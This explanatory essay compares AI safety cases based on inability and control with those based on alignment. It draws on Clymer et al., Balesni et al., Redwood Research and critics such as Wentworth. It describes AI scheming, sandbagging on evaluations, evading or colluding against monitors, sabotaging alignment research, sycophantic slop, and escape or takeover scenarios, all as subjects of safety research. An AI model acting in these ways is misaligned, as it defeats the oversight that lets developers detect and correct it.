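# AI safety cases based on inability and control: a substitute for alignment or a postponement of it

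## What a safety case is, and the kinds of argument it can use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Nuclear plant operators write them to get and keep a licence, and companies in aviation, rail and self-driving cars write them too. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They focus mainly on the risk that such a model causes a catastrophe, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

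The most direct argument that a model is safe is that it is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developer intended. This is hard to establish, because a model with other aims could behave well as long as it predicts that someone will check. A developer can instead argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe whatever its aims, either because it lacks the ability or because safeguards would stop the attempt. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such arguments can replace alignment or only postpone the need for it.

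### Origins in nuclear power and aviation

Safety cases formally entered British nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The Nuclear Installations Act of that year still forbids anyone to run a nuclear installation without a licence. The standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, calls for a valid case at every stage from design to decommissioning. At the design stage the case may be mostly a statement of intent, but by the time the plant runs it needs developed arguments and evidence.

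*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of safety cases in energy, petrochemicals and transport to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s. Those industries had previously assured safety by following design rules, and critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the system is considered unsafe until someone gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

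Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model open to the public, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to draw those capabilities out. The scope allows for improvements that people make to the model after release, up to a limit. If the improvements exceed that limit, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

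A system can be "acceptably safe" and still carry some risk. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* states the starting principle of British law on risk, which is that those who create a risk are responsible for managing it. They must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Many industries combine this duty with fixed thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, risk below the lower one requires no further action, and ALARP applies in between. Aviation regulators use a grid of five levels of likelihood and five levels of severity, in which more severe accidents must be less likely.

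AI has no settled threshold for acceptable risk. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which gave the field most of its vocabulary, offers 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example, with lower figures for worse outcomes. That is 10,000 times the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, for harms of roughly the same size, though the periods may differ. Both figures are only illustrations, but the gap matters because "safe enough" has no definite meaning until someone picks a number. For the worst outcomes, multiplying probability by severity may not work. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh everything else in the calculation. They instead use the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

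Some safety engineers doubt that AI safety cases deserve the name. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. Safety cases for AI tend to begin after the model is finished and to rely on tests having found nothing wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) starts from the fact that AI systems also lack the fixed specification that older safety cases took for granted. Writing a good safety case used to prove that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this may no longer be true now that AI drafts the documents and companies are in a hurry.

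Even in the older industries, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. After the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, the lawyer Haddon-Cave proposed replacing them with "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read both kinds of case together, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases.

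### Inability, control, alignment and deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments an AI developer could use into four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. They call alignment arguments "trustworthiness" arguments.

| Argument | Claim | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
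| Control | The AI could not cause one with these safeguards in place | The robber is in jail |
| Alignment | The AI could cause one but will not | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the AI to be safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond |

Suppose a developer wants to use an inability argument to show that a model couldn't break into a company's servers and copy another model. A red team, a group assigned to think like the adversary, first lists the ways the model might try. The team then devises harmless "proxy tasks" that any such attempt would require, such as spotting weaknesses in a login system from a written description. If the model fails these tasks, the developer infers that it would also fail at the actual attack.

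The inference is only as reliable as the elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model can fail a test because the prompt was poor or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the model to fail even after training on human demonstrations of the task. As a margin of safety, they also want it to fail at much easier versions.

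Control arguments have the same structure, except that the red team now has to get past the safeguards. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work through an invented example. A company wants an AI agent to prepare the data on which it will train other models, and the danger is that the agent secretly corrupts the data. An inability argument fails at once, because in a simulation the agent, when told to corrupt the data, succeeds about half the time. The company adds monitoring, and the red team makes the agent behave as a hostile one would. The team defeats two monitoring schemes. A third, which also reads the agent's internal activity, does better:

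- The automatic monitors miss 1% of attacks.
- Human reviewers wave through 0.5% of the attacks that the monitors flag, which brings the total that escapes notice to 1.495%.
- Half of those fail anyway through the agent's own mistakes, which leaves about 0.75%.

In the example, a judge accepts that figure and the company goes ahead. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the kind of estimate a control argument provides, which is how often an attack would succeed if the agent tried one. The estimate holds only while the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, since a thief could run the agent without monitoring.

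An alignment argument concerns whether a model would do harm, rather than whether it could. For example, a developer might claim that a model never seriously disobeys the rules it has been given. The evidence would be that testers tried to provoke a breach wherever they could reliably judge the model's behaviour, and found none. The developer then has the harder task of arguing that the good behaviour will continue in use. Some rare, untested input might cause the model to misbehave, or the model might be behaving well only until it gets a promising chance to defect. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out for advanced systems would take fundamental advances in research.

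Deference arguments apply when people can no longer assess the evidence themselves. Regulators might ask several AI advisers whether thousands of pages of machine-learning research show that a new system is safe. They can rely on the answer only if the advisers judge at least as well as human decision-makers would and report their judgement honestly. Competence is fairly easy to observe, but honesty needs a separate argument, usually that the advisers are aligned, so deference moves the alignment problem to a different model rather than removing it.

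Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI becomes more capable, developers will rely first on inability arguments, then on control, then on alignment, and finally on deference, which is the order in the table. An AI able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities that an inability argument has to rule out, and control arguments also weaken as models improve. Buhl and colleagues also expect early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to rely on other arguments. A developer can use several arguments in the same case, so that one compensates for the weaknesses of another.

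### Arguments that hold for a misaligned model

Unlike the other two kinds of argument, inability and control arguments can succeed even for a misaligned model, because neither depends on the model's goals.

Balesni and colleagues build their whole scheme around this property. They define misalignment as a discrepancy between an AI system's objectives and those its developers intended. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals: the system hides its aims while someone is looking and acts on them when it expects to get away with it. They then break the risk into three factors:

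P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

An alignment argument is meant to show that the middle factor is small, an inability argument that the first or last is small, and a control argument that the last is small. Because the factors multiply, a developer can assume the worst about the model's aims by setting the middle factor to 1, and still reach a low total if another factor is low enough. For the agent that prepares training data, setting the first two factors to 1 leaves a total of 0.75%, the figure from the control test.

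Balesni and colleagues make this pessimistic assumption deliberately. They have no evidence that the agent in their example is scheming, but they treat it as untrusted because it is capable enough that nobody can easily rule scheming out. They write that a safety case "cannot be primarily based on" alignment at present, since researchers do not agree on how to make a strong argument for alignment, or on whether one is possible. They do accept evidence of alignment as support. Their imagined company gives its agent 1,000 staged opportunities to misbehave, and the agent behaves safely and honestly in 99.9% of them. The company adds this result to the case, but the conclusion does not depend on it.

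Inability and control arguments are not completely independent of the model's aims. A model's abilities don't depend on its aims, but its test scores might, because a model that aims to look harmless has a reason to sandbag. The developer then has to show that the model is unable to sandbag, or detect it when it does, or use training to elicit its full performance. Balesni and colleagues call this last approach an open research problem. Control arguments have a similar problem when one AI system monitors another, because the developer has to show that the monitor can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues would do so with an alignment argument about the monitor. Balesni and colleagues first try an inability argument, using a weaker monitor that fails tests of the reasoning scheming requires, but in their example that monitor turns out to be too weak to catch the agent.

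### What "solving alignment" can mean

Whether inability and control are a substitute for alignment depends on how much "alignment" includes, since the word can refer to anything from a modest achievement to a very large one.

The smallest is a single model that people can trust in a single use. For the data-preparing agent, this would mean good reason to believe that it will not corrupt the data during the year the company plans to run it. Clymer and colleagues' alignment arguments are this size because they cover one setting and one period.

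A method that also works on the next models would be a larger achievement. Balesni and colleagues sketch a possible method, in which researchers study models weak enough for signs of scheming to be visible and find out which features of training produce them. Developers would then train new models without those features. This is useful only if findings from one kind of training carry over to another, and one well-behaved model is not enough to show that they do.

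The largest would be a method that works for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Clymer and colleagues describe systems that produce thousands of pages of specialised research a day, more than the few qualified experts could reliably assess. The ordinary way to confirm that a method worked is to look at what the model does and judge whether it is good, and at that point people could no longer do this.

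Clymer and colleagues suggest that to align arbitrarily powerful AI, people need only build systems at least as trustworthy and as competent at AI research as they are, and "then use them to finish the job." OpenAI had announced a similar plan in 2023. If this works, one model that people can trust for one use, alignment research, could eventually lead to a method for aligning superintelligence. If it does not, a company could produce sound safety cases for a long series of increasingly capable models and still be no closer to such a method.

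A developer who relies on inability and control faces two questions. The first is whether it is harder or easier to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe than to show that it would not. The second is whether alignment gets closer to being solved while these arguments hold. During that time, the developer can use its models without having solved alignment in any of the three senses, but without progress it will end up with the same problem and more capable models.

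## The case for relying on capability limits and control first

*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (January 2024) is the best-known case for relying on control. It was written by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief executive and chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They argue that nobody can yet verify that a capable model is not scheming, and that a model's capabilities are easier to test than its motives. In their view, a developer should therefore assume the worst about the model's motives and set up safeguards that would hold even then. Meanwhile, the developer can use the model for useful work, including alignment research.

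Greenblatt and Shlegeris start with capability limits because, while models are weak, testing for dangerous capabilities is the easiest way to show that they are safe. They plan to use control once a model starts to look dangerous. They want developers to work on alignment too, so that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both control and alignment fail. In 2024 they thought control deserved at least roughly as much investment as alignment. They also expected it to be a much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming over the next eight years.

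### Testing abilities instead of motives

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris gave two reasons why a developer might fail to expose a scheming model even after giving it many chances to misbehave. First, the model may be able to tell a test from real use, because it is hard to imitate the inside of an AI company six months in the future, full of software that other AI systems have only just written. Second, the model may misbehave very rarely. Suppose a developer runs it a million times before release and a billion times afterwards. If it misbehaves at random in one run in 100 million, there is only about a 1% chance that it does so during testing, but it will do so about ten times in use. Shlegeris doubted that the models of 2025 could randomise this precisely, but he did not want a safety argument to depend on that inability.

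He also thinks developers need a plan for the case where a model might be misaligned and nobody can tell. He would be surprised if anyone could get the probability of scheming below 5% by the time AI does most of the research inside AI companies. Companies might use the model anyway, because a more careless competitor is close behind or because another AI has already escaped. They could change the training and try again, but after seven attempts they might have seven models that all look somewhat misaligned. Greenblatt said in his own interview with 80,000 Hours that people in AI safety had focused too much on optimistic scenarios, when much of the risk lies in desperate and rushed ones.

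Tests of ability depend much less on how the model chooses to behave, because a red team plans the attacks and trains the model to carry them out. The red team has to be at least as good as the model at finding attacks. Redwood Research thought this was realistic for the first very useful AI systems, because the red team has more time to think, knows what the safeguards are, and can try again after a failure, while a model that fails and gives itself away may not get a second chance.

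Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare this to the way companies protect themselves from spies. A company can't make sure that none of its employees is a spy, so it limits the harm a few spies could do. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that the comparison is imperfect because copies of one model are either all scheming or all not scheming. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who checks a sensitive action is probably honest. On the other hand, spies can go home and talk to each other in private, while a developer controls almost everything that goes into and out of a model. The developer can also stage as many temptations as it likes, and whatever it learns about one copy applies to the rest.

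The tests are still imprecise. If a control evaluation estimates that a scheming model has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood Research would put the real figure at 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might be wrong. By that estimate, the 0.75% that satisfied the judge in Balesni and colleagues' invented example would be much too low.

### Why catching the model counts as success

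Redwood's standard is that a scheming model should not cause a catastrophe before its developer catches it. This is much easier to meet than a requirement to stop every attack indefinitely.

Suppose a company uses a model in 100 different settings, and in each of them an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of exposing the model. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that the first attack decides the outcome, and the company has a 90% chance of catching it whichever setting the model picks. On this argument, the company should not treat the settings as 100 independent chances of 10%, which would make a catastrophe almost certain.

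Many attacks would simply fail without anyone noticing. For example, a company can automatically discard the actions that look most suspicious and have the model try again, which is much cheaper than asking people to investigate. If the model keeps attacking until it either succeeds or gives itself away, then

P(catastrophe) = P(an attack succeeds) / [P(an attack succeeds) + P(the company catches it)]

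If 10% of attacks succeed and the company catches another 10%, the risk that an attack succeeds before the company catches one is 50%. If discarding suspicious actions cuts the share that succeed to 1%, that risk falls to about 9%, even though the company still catches only 10% of attacks.

Both calculations assume that the danger ends when the company catches the model. Shlegeris acknowledges that this is a large assumption, since a company under pressure might keep using the model.

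### AI that is useful before it is uncontrollable

The strategy only makes sense if some AI systems are both worth using and possible to control. Redwood Research uses the term "transformatively useful" for AI that could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research and some other work, perhaps 30-fold. Such a system would need to plan, write software and understand its own situation, and those skills would probably make it very dangerous without safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect developers to build transformatively useful AI before they build AI that nobody can control. The control window is the range of capability in which a model could take over without control measures but not with them.

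A model could escape control if it were far better than any team of people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that the first transformatively useful AI will not be that far ahead at everything, because if it were, an earlier and weaker system would already have been transformatively useful. It could still be that far ahead at hacking alone. They thought this unlikely unless developers trained for it, since a model's skills tend to improve together, though they noted that they had few examples. They found it harder to justify their belief that a model without such an extreme skill could not get past careful safeguards. Their conclusion that doing so seemed very hard came from thinking through many cases rather than from tests.

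They also doubt that a developer would gain much by moving quickly to stronger models. Suppose that making all existing safety work obsolete would take people 30 years of research, and that setting up safeguards takes three months. With a model that speeds research up 30-fold, the whole job takes a year and three months. With one that speeds it up 3,000-fold, the research takes less than four days, but the safeguards still take three months. The developer saves about a year but has to control a far more dangerous model.

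### Ways to buy time

Control could provide more time for alignment research in several ways, some of which would work even if AI turned out to be bad at that research.

The most ambitious plan is to have controlled models do that research. It might be enough for them to align a system that falls short of superintelligence but outperforms the best human experts, including at judging what to do next. The system would have to be aligned well enough that people could hand it the remaining decisions. It might then work on aligning its successors, or conclude that some other route is safer.

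A developer that can safely use the models it already has also loses less by waiting before it builds stronger ones. In 2024 Redwood Research expected the leading companies to have one to three years between reaching transformatively useful AI and facing serious danger from other developers' AI. Controlled AI might lengthen that period by helping governments enforce rules and track computing power. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that control would take about 10% of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the speed of the company's work. They also warned that companies developing AI as fast as possible might go from useful to uncontrollable AI in six months or a year.

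Studying powerful models under control could give researchers better evidence of danger. They could examine the systems that worry them instead of weaker substitutes, and could use AI to produce risk assessments that outsiders can follow. That evidence might persuade governments and companies to pause. A pause at that stage would be harder to coordinate than an earlier one, because more companies would be close to building dangerous AI and would have more to gain by carrying on. But the case for it would be much easier to make. Shlegeris agreed with his 80,000 Hours interviewer's suggestion that control would go well with a pause around human-level AI.

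Catching a misaligned model would be the most direct evidence, though Shlegeris does not expect it to convince everyone. If he already thought there was a 30% chance that the model was misaligned, catching it would only raise that probability about threefold. Sceptics could dismiss the incident as AI doing something odd, and a rival company could claim that its competitor had rigged the model. He puts more weight on what the developer learns. The developer can repeat the situation with small changes to see when the model attacks, and use the recorded attempt to train a system that detects the next one. If a company catches its model and keeps using it, Shlegeris thinks the company may well be safer the day after the incident than the day before. It already suspected the model, and it now knows more about how the model attacks and has seen one attempt fail.

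Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something similar for early human-level AI. It argues that even if researchers can't solve alignment, they can find a way to catch and fix misalignment. Developers would therefore give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course after building a misaligned model. Redwood's plan also covers the case where the developer can't fix the model and uses it anyway.

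Finally, control could make it possible to bargain with models. A model that expects to be able to take over has little reason to work for payment. If it can't take over, it might do better by accepting an offer, such as a promise to keep a copy of its weights and reward it later. The developer can also check whether the model is doing its part. People who favour such deals admit that developers still need a way to make promises that a model would have reason to believe.

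### Why AI might have to do the alignment research

Delegating alignment research to an AI that might be scheming is an odd choice, but there are three main arguments for it. They involve different jobs for the AI, some much easier to supervise than others.

People may not be clever enough to solve alignment for systems much smarter than themselves. If so, the AI would have to supply the central ideas, and people would have to supervise something that understands the problem better than they do. This would be the hardest job to control, because the open questions would be conceptual and researchers can't simply run an experiment to check the answers.

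People might also be able to solve the problem but be too few to do it. If the field of AI safety were 1,000 times larger, it might not need to delegate the work to AI. The field is unlikely to grow that much in time, but a company with enough computing power can run a great many copies of a model. Most of the work would be ordinary machine-learning research, such as deliberately training misaligned models and testing methods on them. Deciding which projects are worth doing would be harder to delegate.

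The third argument is that alignment will be much easier to solve once researchers can run fast trials on the actual systems they want to align. People could do much of this research themselves, but to work quickly enough they would need capable AI assistants, and safeguards in case those assistants were misaligned. This is the least demanding version of the case, since people could still choose the questions and interpret the results.

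All three arguments depend on whether a scheming model would do good research, and control researchers have worked less on that question than on preventing sudden disasters. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that his team had begun to focus on it only in the few months before the interview, and found it much more confusing. A company that finds its model hacking a data centre knows that something is wrong, but slightly worse performance on alignment research than on similar work probably won't convince anyone that something is wrong.

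### Limits that proponents accept

Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not expect control to work for arbitrarily powerful AI. It depends on overseers the developer can trust, meaning people and any models too weak to scheme, and the most capable model must not be too far ahead of them. In 2024 Redwood Research considered it obvious that GPT-4 was not scheming and planned to use models like it as monitors. Redwood wrote that it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developer. The number of copies also matters, because if a company runs ten times as many copies of a model, the same staff can review only a tenth as large a share of their actions.

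Shlegeris also thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover probably comes from AI smarter than the systems he works on. This is close to the main objection in Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which Shlegeris, in his reply, called a reasonable account of control's main limitations. He wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be", but the objection did not persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of AI safety research effort. He thinks it is good to stop the first powerful AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research, whatever comes later. He also expects control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the term is vague. Others would give control a larger share. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu guesses that his readers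 should be split about evenly between alignment and control.

Shlegeris has become less ambitious about safety cases. When he and Greenblatt began working on control, they were attracted partly by the possibility that a company might use it in a safety case to show that the risk from scheming was low. By 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this seemed "pretty implausible" and that he had stopped thinking about it. He could list about 40 measures that would probably deal with most of the problem, and none was especially hard, but he now expected companies to adopt far fewer. He concentrates on measures that take little effort, and thinks cutting the risk of a takeover from 30% to 15% is well worthwhile. A 15% risk would still exceed every threshold that safety engineers have proposed, so control can be worth doing even when it can't support a claim that the model is acceptably safe.

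### Why they put alignment off

Greenblatt and Shlegeris deliberately defer the hardest part of alignment. In 2024 Redwood Research did not think any research direction that could make control unnecessary was overwhelmingly likely to work, and it thought it plausible that ten more years of research would not be enough. Companies might build dangerous AI before then, and they would need safeguards that don't depend on a scientific breakthrough. If the three arguments for delegation are right, alignment research will also go faster later, when researchers have far more labour and can experiment on the actual systems.

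They do not want anyone to forget that the problem remains. They ask companies to commit to keeping control measures on every model that could plausibly scheme, until the companies have "an extremely solid argument for alignment". They also object to calling a controlled model "aligned", because control works only while people stay vigilant, and people who believe a model is aligned may stop watching it.

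Greenblatt and Shlegeris's plan also requires companies to delay superintelligence. They expect people to want it eventually, but think it could wait for decades while weaker AI solves other problems. They suggest that the public ask companies to keep their models under control and to avoid building wildly superintelligent AI in the meantime.

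## The case that this postpones the hard problem

Greenblatt and Shlegeris put off the hardest part of alignment because they expect to be better placed to deal with it later. Critics dispute that expectation. John Wentworth thinks control addresses only a small part of the risk, and Alek Westover thinks the delay is itself dangerous. Jan Leike doubts that anyone can measure how much protection control gives. Jan Kulveit thinks control could make a catastrophe more likely by preventing the smaller incidents that would frighten people into acting.

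### Slop instead of scheming

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies have AI at roughly human level. In the second, they have superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower people unless someone has first solved technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. He thinks it is sensible to estimate a 2% to 20% chance that early AI will scheme successfully. But he thinks most of the danger comes in the second stage, and that early AI therefore matters mainly for whether it helps people prepare for superintelligence.

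He expects it to fail at this by producing slop, meaning work that looks sound on inspection but isn't, without any intent to deceive. A company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces a plausible proposal. The company's researchers have only worked on weaker systems, and they can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without taking the risk they are trying to avoid. They approve it, the company goes ahead, and the proposal doesn't work. In this scenario no model schemes, and every control measure could have worked perfectly.

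Wentworth compares the researchers' position to looking at AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks" with tiny fanned tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who had never seen one couldn't tell the pictures were wrong until somebody checked a real chick.

Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal or prove that it works may not help, because the AI may find an argument that satisfies the researchers long before it finds a correct solution. A sycophantic AI may supply clever arguments for the team's favourite idea. The proposal could be bad even if tools show that the AI is not scheming. The plan could also fail because the company's leaders want an alignment team only for appearances, or because they simplify a good solution so much that it no longer works.

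One commenter asked whether AI solving long-standing problems in physics and biology would also be good at alignment. Wentworth predicted that the same AI would make checkable breakthroughs in other fields but produce slop in alignment. Training rewards answers that evaluators prefer. When answers are hard to verify, evaluators make predictable mistakes, and an answer that exploits those mistakes can score higher than a correct one.

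Researchers might instead learn something from controlling early AI that would help with superintelligence. Wentworth doubts this too, and points out that most control researchers do not expect their methods to carry over. He imagines developers reaching human-level AI by letting a model reason at far greater length, until its written reasoning resembles a whole society's records. Nobody could read it all, and samples would mean little out of context. The text might also reveal little about what the system does, just as a charity can discuss poverty constantly without reducing it. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence would not solve this, because each generation would have to get the next one to do the alignment work properly.

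Shlegeris accepts much of this, but he thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who would ignore deliberate subversion by early AI. He has not published a detailed estimate of how much early scheming matters. Such an estimate would require forecasting, for example, whether an escaped AI would push developers into building a superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

Shlegeris objected that Wentworth's position seemed to require that it didn't matter whether huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against their developers. Wentworth answered that he thought other outcomes were more likely. For example, the critical AI systems might arrive before there were huge numbers of such AIs, or reading the AIs' reasoning might still be enough to expose the scheming.

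Shlegeris's best answer to Wentworth was that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is also scheming, because a company that struggles to spot honest mistakes will struggle more with deliberate ones. Wentworth replied that scheming was unlikely to be the main obstacle at that point. He argued that if both stayed at about their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger barrier to using AI for alignment.

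Shlegeris and Wentworth also disagreed about how easy it is to catch an AI that lies. Suppose a company asks an AI a question whose numerical answer would take a person eight hours to work out. Shlegeris would ask the question twice, in different words, and have the AI explain its reasoning each time. To get away with a lie, the AI would have to reach the same wrong answer with consistent explanations. Wentworth thought a capable liar would do this easily, by making a subtle mistake that people naturally make or by repeating an error that most experts believe. Shlegeris strongly disagreed that mostly solving the problem was likely to be very hard, and said he was working on it.

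Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found where they disagreed, but neither had made a detailed case. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### What the numbers depend on

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* put numbers on the two stages. People survive only if they get through both:

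P(survival) = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

The commenter set the early risk at 10% and the later risk at 99%, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. In the model, an extra billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of getting through whichever stage it is spent on. Spending it on control cuts the early risk to 5% and raises the chance of survival to 0.95%, while spending it on alignment cuts the later risk to 98% and raises the chance of survival to 1.8%.

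The commenter concluded that alignment and control were both well worth the money, because even 0.05 percentage points is a large gain when the whole future is at stake. But the same figures support Wentworth's view of where the next billion should go, since alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control does. Even if control removed all the early risk, the chance of survival would reach only 1%.

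Most of that difference comes from setting the later risk at 99%. If the later risk is 20%, survival starts at 72%. Control raises it to 76%. Doubling the odds of alignment, as before, cuts the later risk to about 11% and raises survival to 80%. Alignment is still the better use of the money, but now by a factor of two.

Greenblatt's estimate falls between these cases but much closer to the second. On a Redwood Research podcast, he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. (His figure for all AI catastrophes, including a seizure of power by people, was about 50%.) If the early risk is 10%, a total of 35% implies a later risk of about 28%.

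| Later risk | Survival with no extra spending | Extra billion on control | Extra billion on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 28% | 65% | 69% | 75% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 80% |

Doubling the odds of getting through a stage with risk r multiplies the overall chance of survival by 2/(2 − r), so the gain is larger when the stage is more dangerous. If both stages carried a risk of 10%, control and alignment would be worth about the same, and if the early stage were more dangerous, control would be worth more. The model's result therefore mostly restates Wentworth's premise that the later stage is much more dangerous.

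The commenter also assumed that a billion dollars achieves as much in control as in alignment, while Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected control to be much more tractable. If the later risk were 20% and a billion dollars spent on control removed the early risk entirely, survival would reach 80%, the same as if the money had been spent on alignment. If the later risk were 99%, no amount of progress on control could raise survival to the level achieved by spending the money on alignment.

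More seriously, the model treats the two stages as independent, although the main argument for control is that a safe first stage makes the second one safer, because controlled AI does alignment research or because people use the time well. Suppose control halves the early risk and lowers the later risk from 99% to 98.9%. Survival is then about 1.05%, and the 0.1-point drop in the later risk contributes nearly twice as much to the improvement as halving the early risk. To match the money spent on alignment, control would have to bring the later risk down to about 98.1%, or to about 16% in the case that starts at 20%.

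This could also happen in ways other than better research. The discussion *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* suggests using controlled AI to produce frightening demonstrations, or to find out what people around the world want in a way that helps them act together. Either might gain more time. A commenter who still praised Wentworth's article a year later thought it gave too little weight to the chance that such evidence would make developers more cautious.

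Control could also raise the later risk. Wentworth's story depends on early AI making people think they can handle stronger AI, and a company with good safeguards might be more willing to believe this. If control halves the early risk but raises the later risk from 20% to a little over 24%, the total risk does not fall. If the later risk is already 99%, a rise to 99.05% is enough to cancel the benefit.

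### The cost of waiting

*Three visions for diffuse control*, Westover's contribution to the series *Considerations in diffuse control* (2026), discusses the plan to make possibly misaligned AI do alignment research under supervision. Westover works on control but still finds this uncomfortable, and worries about both leaving the alignment problem until later and giving it to an untrusted party.

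Nobody knows how much serial time alignment will take, meaning time spent on steps that have to follow one another and that extra researchers cannot shorten. In Redwood's example, AI that speeds research up 30-fold finishes 30 years of work in a year and three months. If three of those 30 years are spent waiting for long experiments that AI cannot speed up, the work takes just over four years, which is longer than the one to three years Redwood expected the leading companies to have.

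If alignment is extremely difficult, people who postpone it may also discover this too late to agree on a pause, or only after they have lost control. Circumstances might be worse by then. The plan depends on the leading company being willing to spend heavily on safety at the critical moment, and that company might not be willing.

People usually try to do very important work themselves, but delegating this research would also mean giving it to an AI that might want it to fail. The AI might find it easy to withhold effort or deliberately do the research badly in a field where people find it hard to recognise progress.

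Westover finds the reasons for delegating plausible, such as the shortage of human researchers, and treats the plan as one option among several. The others include halting AI development immediately, having people try to solve alignment before powerful AI arrives, and gradually extending the tasks on which AI can be trusted. But Westover had not given enough weight to the general case against delay, and after doing so became keener on ambitious alignment research and on trying to automate alignment research immediately, to see where it gets stuck. Trying to automate it now would partly answer the worry about discovering the difficulty too late, though it might also speed up AI development in general.

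The best reply to the objection is that the postponed problem should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* accepts that control becomes infeasible once systems are capable enough. But people would have to align only the AI to which they hand over safety research and strategy, and it should be only slightly more capable than that work requires. People could still partly understand such an AI, which would make it easier to align.

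In the discussion of Wentworth's article, one defender of control argued that this might not even need new research agendas. A critic agreed that aiming for trustworthy AI only slightly above human level made the plan much better, but remained nervous because the methods that would best justify removing the safeguards also seemed to have the most unanswered research questions.

The narrower goal does not help if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved. Lucius Bushnaq, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that companies would use controlled AI to speed up work on superintelligence as well as on alignment. If alignment needs ten more years and superintelligence needs five, AI that makes all research ten times as fast shortens these to twelve months and six months, so superintelligence still comes first.

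Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options at that stage, though that does not make the objection wrong. He still thought that making AI safer for a given amount of usefulness was a good bet. Greenblatt argued that preventing sabotage would help build superintelligence only to the extent that the AI would otherwise have sabotaged that work. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, suggested that a scheming AI would be more likely to hold back on safety research than on capabilities research, in which case control would help safety more. Bushnaq was not convinced, because a superintelligence might be as dangerous to earlier AI as to people, so a scheming AI might want to sabotage either kind of research. Lifland later added that sabotage may be harder to hide in capabilities research, because progress there is easier to measure.

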